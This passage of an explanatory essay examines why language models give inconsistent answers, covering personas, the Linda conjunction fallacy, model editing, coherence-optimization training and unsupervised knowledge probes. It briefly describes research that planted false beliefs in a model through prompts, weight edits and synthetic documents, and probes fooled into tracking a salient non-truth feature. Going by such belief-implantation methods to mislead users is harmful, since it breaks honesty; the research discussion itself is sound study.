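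A failure to improve is also weak evidence, because assigning a persona can make a model perform worse. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert personas lowered a model's scores in all four subject areas of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's performance on practical tasks fell by up to 19% when prompts gave it an irrelevant racial identity. If a chatbot still gets the Linda problem wrong when assigned the persona of a statistician, the persona itself may be lowering its accuracy.

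As a stopgap, users can ask the model to answer as an expert. *Principled Personas* (2025) argues that a model should ideally be competent without being told it is an expert, so the lasting fix has to come from the developer.

Correct answers need explaining too. *What's the Problem, Linda?* (2023) asks whether ChatGPT solves the Linda problem by reasoning or by imitating people who know the answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a useful check, an altered version of the problem that states that Linda is active in the feminist movement and then asks whether she is more probably a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The second answer is correct because the question states it, so a model that had only learned to answer "bank teller" would fail.

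### When pooling creates the mistake

Pooling becomes a serious possibility when the researcher asks for the two probabilities in separate conversations. Suppose a chatbot has two equally weighted personas. One thinks people often end up in surprising jobs, and gives 0.30 for "bank teller" and 0.24 for "feminist bank teller". The other gives 0.05 and 0.04. Both are coherent, but in a quarter of the pairs of conversations the researcher will get 0.05 for "bank teller" and 0.24 for "feminist bank teller".

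Over many conversations at temperature 1, the averages will approach 0.175 and 0.14, which obey the conjunction rule. Coherent averages are better evidence of pooling than coherent answers within one conversation, because a single careless reasoner could make its second answer fit its first. If the averages are incoherent, the wording of the questions may have changed the personas' weights, but the researcher would need independent evidence of that change.

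### Whose belief does an edit change?

The same diagnoses apply when researchers try to change what a model believes. Model editing means altering a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Hase and colleagues made one such edit to a small model to change where a woman called Grace Stone Coates had studied. The change should have made "politician" her most likely occupation, instead of "Hollywood producer", in the invented world the model had learned about. The model learned the new school but didn't change the occupation. It also didn't accept a sentence saying that the new claim about her school was true.

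After edits that should also have changed the answer to a second question, the model gave the right new answer to the edited question every time, but to the second question only 1% of the time.

Hase and colleagues offer three explanations for such failures, and only one of them, an inability to keep beliefs consistent, is clearly bad reasoning. If the editing method is at fault, it may have changed a phrase without giving the model a new belief. If the model is reproducing its training text, it may be doing what its developers trained it to do.

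An edit is also usually a sentence with no speaker or source, so it might change what one simulated author believes without changing what the others believe. A later answer that doesn't reflect the edit would then come from a different simulated author.

In this experiment, some of the inconsistency was clearly present before the edits. The model's probabilities for sentences and their negations violated the probability axioms by an average of 0.22 before the edits and 0.23 afterwards. It had memorised sentences containing "not" but apparently hadn't learned what the word meant. Personas probably explain little of the inconsistency, because the researchers added errors to the training sentences at random rather than inventing authors with conflicting outlooks.

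For larger models, there is better evidence against the editing method. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares three ways of giving Llama 3 70B a false belief: stating it in a prompt, editing the weights directly, and training the model on synthetic documents that treat it as true. The prompt and the documents also changed the model's answers on related matters, while direct editing did not. So the same model could draw the consequences of the claim when it received it another way. It is still unclear whether the belief that changed was the model's or a persona's, because a model that follows a prompt may only be answering as if the claim were true.

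Researchers could edit a fact in the model, such as which school someone attended, and then question several personas who ought to know it, such as the Assistant, a biographer and a former colleague. They could ask each persona about the school and about an occupation that follows from it. If only the Assistant reports both the new school and the new occupation, the edit has probably changed one persona's beliefs. If all three report the new school but none reports the new occupation, the edit has probably changed little more than the wording of an answer.

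### Making answers agree

Developers might hope to avoid these questions by training models to be consistent. Several recent methods look for a set of answers that support each other, without using any answer key. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ as

$$\sum_n \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1}),$$

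where the probabilities come from a language model. Coherence is high when each answer is easy to predict from the others. To increase it, a program repeatedly picks one question and has the model answer it again with all the other current answers in view.

Answers can be coherent, in the sense of being predictable from each other, and still violate the probability axioms. Someone who always chooses the description that best fits the person will commit the conjunction fallacy about Linda and everyone like her. Those answers are easy to predict from each other, so training for mutual predictability could reinforce the mistake.

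An example from Qiu and colleagues shows how a minority view can be the most coherent. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The rest put mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on chips, with 17.5% of all people choosing each of the four combinations. Mayonnaise is the least popular choice for each food, at 30% against 35% for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair of choices, and so the most coherent.

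They also tried the method on 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. Claude 3.5 Haiku rewrote its answers over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, while the emotional answers changed little. By the end, an answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

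Qiu and colleagues call this setup "lightly cherry-picked", and two other setups gave less consistent results in the same direction. The experiment shows the method settling on one persona for every question, including questions that persona suits badly. On those questions, the diagnosis among the four would be that the model is using the wrong persona, and a consistency test would no longer reveal it. Qiu and colleagues measured style, so the experiment doesn't show that the answers became less accurate.

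Their defence is that the language model supplying the probabilities has already learned a great deal about the world, so most false but coherent sets of answers are improbable. This works only if true answers are more probable under the model than its average answers are. That condition seems to have held on school mathematics problems, where a small Llama model's accuracy rose from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds. The model also improved on problems outside the set it was rewriting.

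Coherence can help a model predict the political opinions of either party. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, had a model infer a group's survey answers by finding the set that fitted together best. They then gave a model these answers as examples for predicting the group's views on other questions. The predictions were right 81.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% when the examples came from real survey data. The method helped with both Democrats and Republicans. The prompt named the group whose opinions the model inferred, and the coherence of those opinions did not indicate which party was right.

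Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a related result about probes in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. One method searches a model's activations for a feature that behaves like knowledge by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its denial to sum to 1 and to be close to 0 or 1. They showed that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet this requirement perfectly. If $h$ is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, a probe can assign $h$ to "yes" and $1-h$ to "no", even if $h$ is unrelated to truth.

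In one experiment, researchers gave models film reviews and added, at random, that a character called Alice thought each review was positive or negative. The prompt described her as an expert whom everyone copied. Probes meant to detect whether a review was favourable learned to predict Alice's opinion instead. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods and found none that worked reliably when some other feature stood out more than truth.

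Developers who train a model for consistency also need an independent check on its accuracy, even if the check covers only a few of the questions. This is easy for the conjunction fallacy, because the right answer follows from the rule that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone.

### Who should fix it

Hase and colleagues compare language models with databases, which have no aim of their own to store only true or consistent information. If a model is like a database, they say, its inconsistencies are the fault of the people who built it. They think the comparison may fail for models trained to be truthful, because that training may make rational norms apply to them. But developers can be responsible for a model's contradictory answers whether or not those norms apply to it.

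If two articles in an encyclopedia give different years for a composer's death, the publisher should correct the error even if each contributor is consistent, because readers consult the encyclopedia as a single work. A company that presents a chatbot as a single adviser invites users to rely on it in the same way.

Suppose a marketing firm asks a chatbot which group is larger, bank tellers or feminist bank tellers, and spends its budget based on the wrong answer. The firm loses the same amount whether the chatbot reasoned badly or spoke as the wrong persona. Imperatrice and colleagues point out that a small change in a probability can matter when software acts on it. If a customer-service system handles a request automatically when the model gives its preferred answer a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes the request to a person, a shift from 83% to 77% sends the request to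 a person even though the model's preferred answer stays the same.

How much consistency to demand depends on what kind of product the company has offered. A tool that simulates survey respondents ought to reproduce the conjunction fallacy. On contested questions, such as whether a parent may read a teenager's diary, an adviser could be consistent by giving every parent the same considerations instead of the same verdict. The demand should also take into account the effort that consistency requires. Hase and colleagues note that an agent shouldn't spend all its time and energy keeping its beliefs coherent at the expense of its other goals.

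Whether something meets a standard of this kind does not determine whether it is rational. For example, a company could add code to its chatbot that lowers the probability of "feminist bank teller" whenever it exceeds the probability of "bank teller". The chatbot would then pass the conjunction test, although the underlying model would still judge Linda as before. An interpretivist might count the model and the added code together as one coherent believer, but only if the corrected probability also guided the chatbot's later answers and decisions. If the chatbot went on to recommend advertising to feminist bank tellers on the grounds that they outnumber bank tellers, the code would have corrected the displayed probability but not the mistaken judgment.
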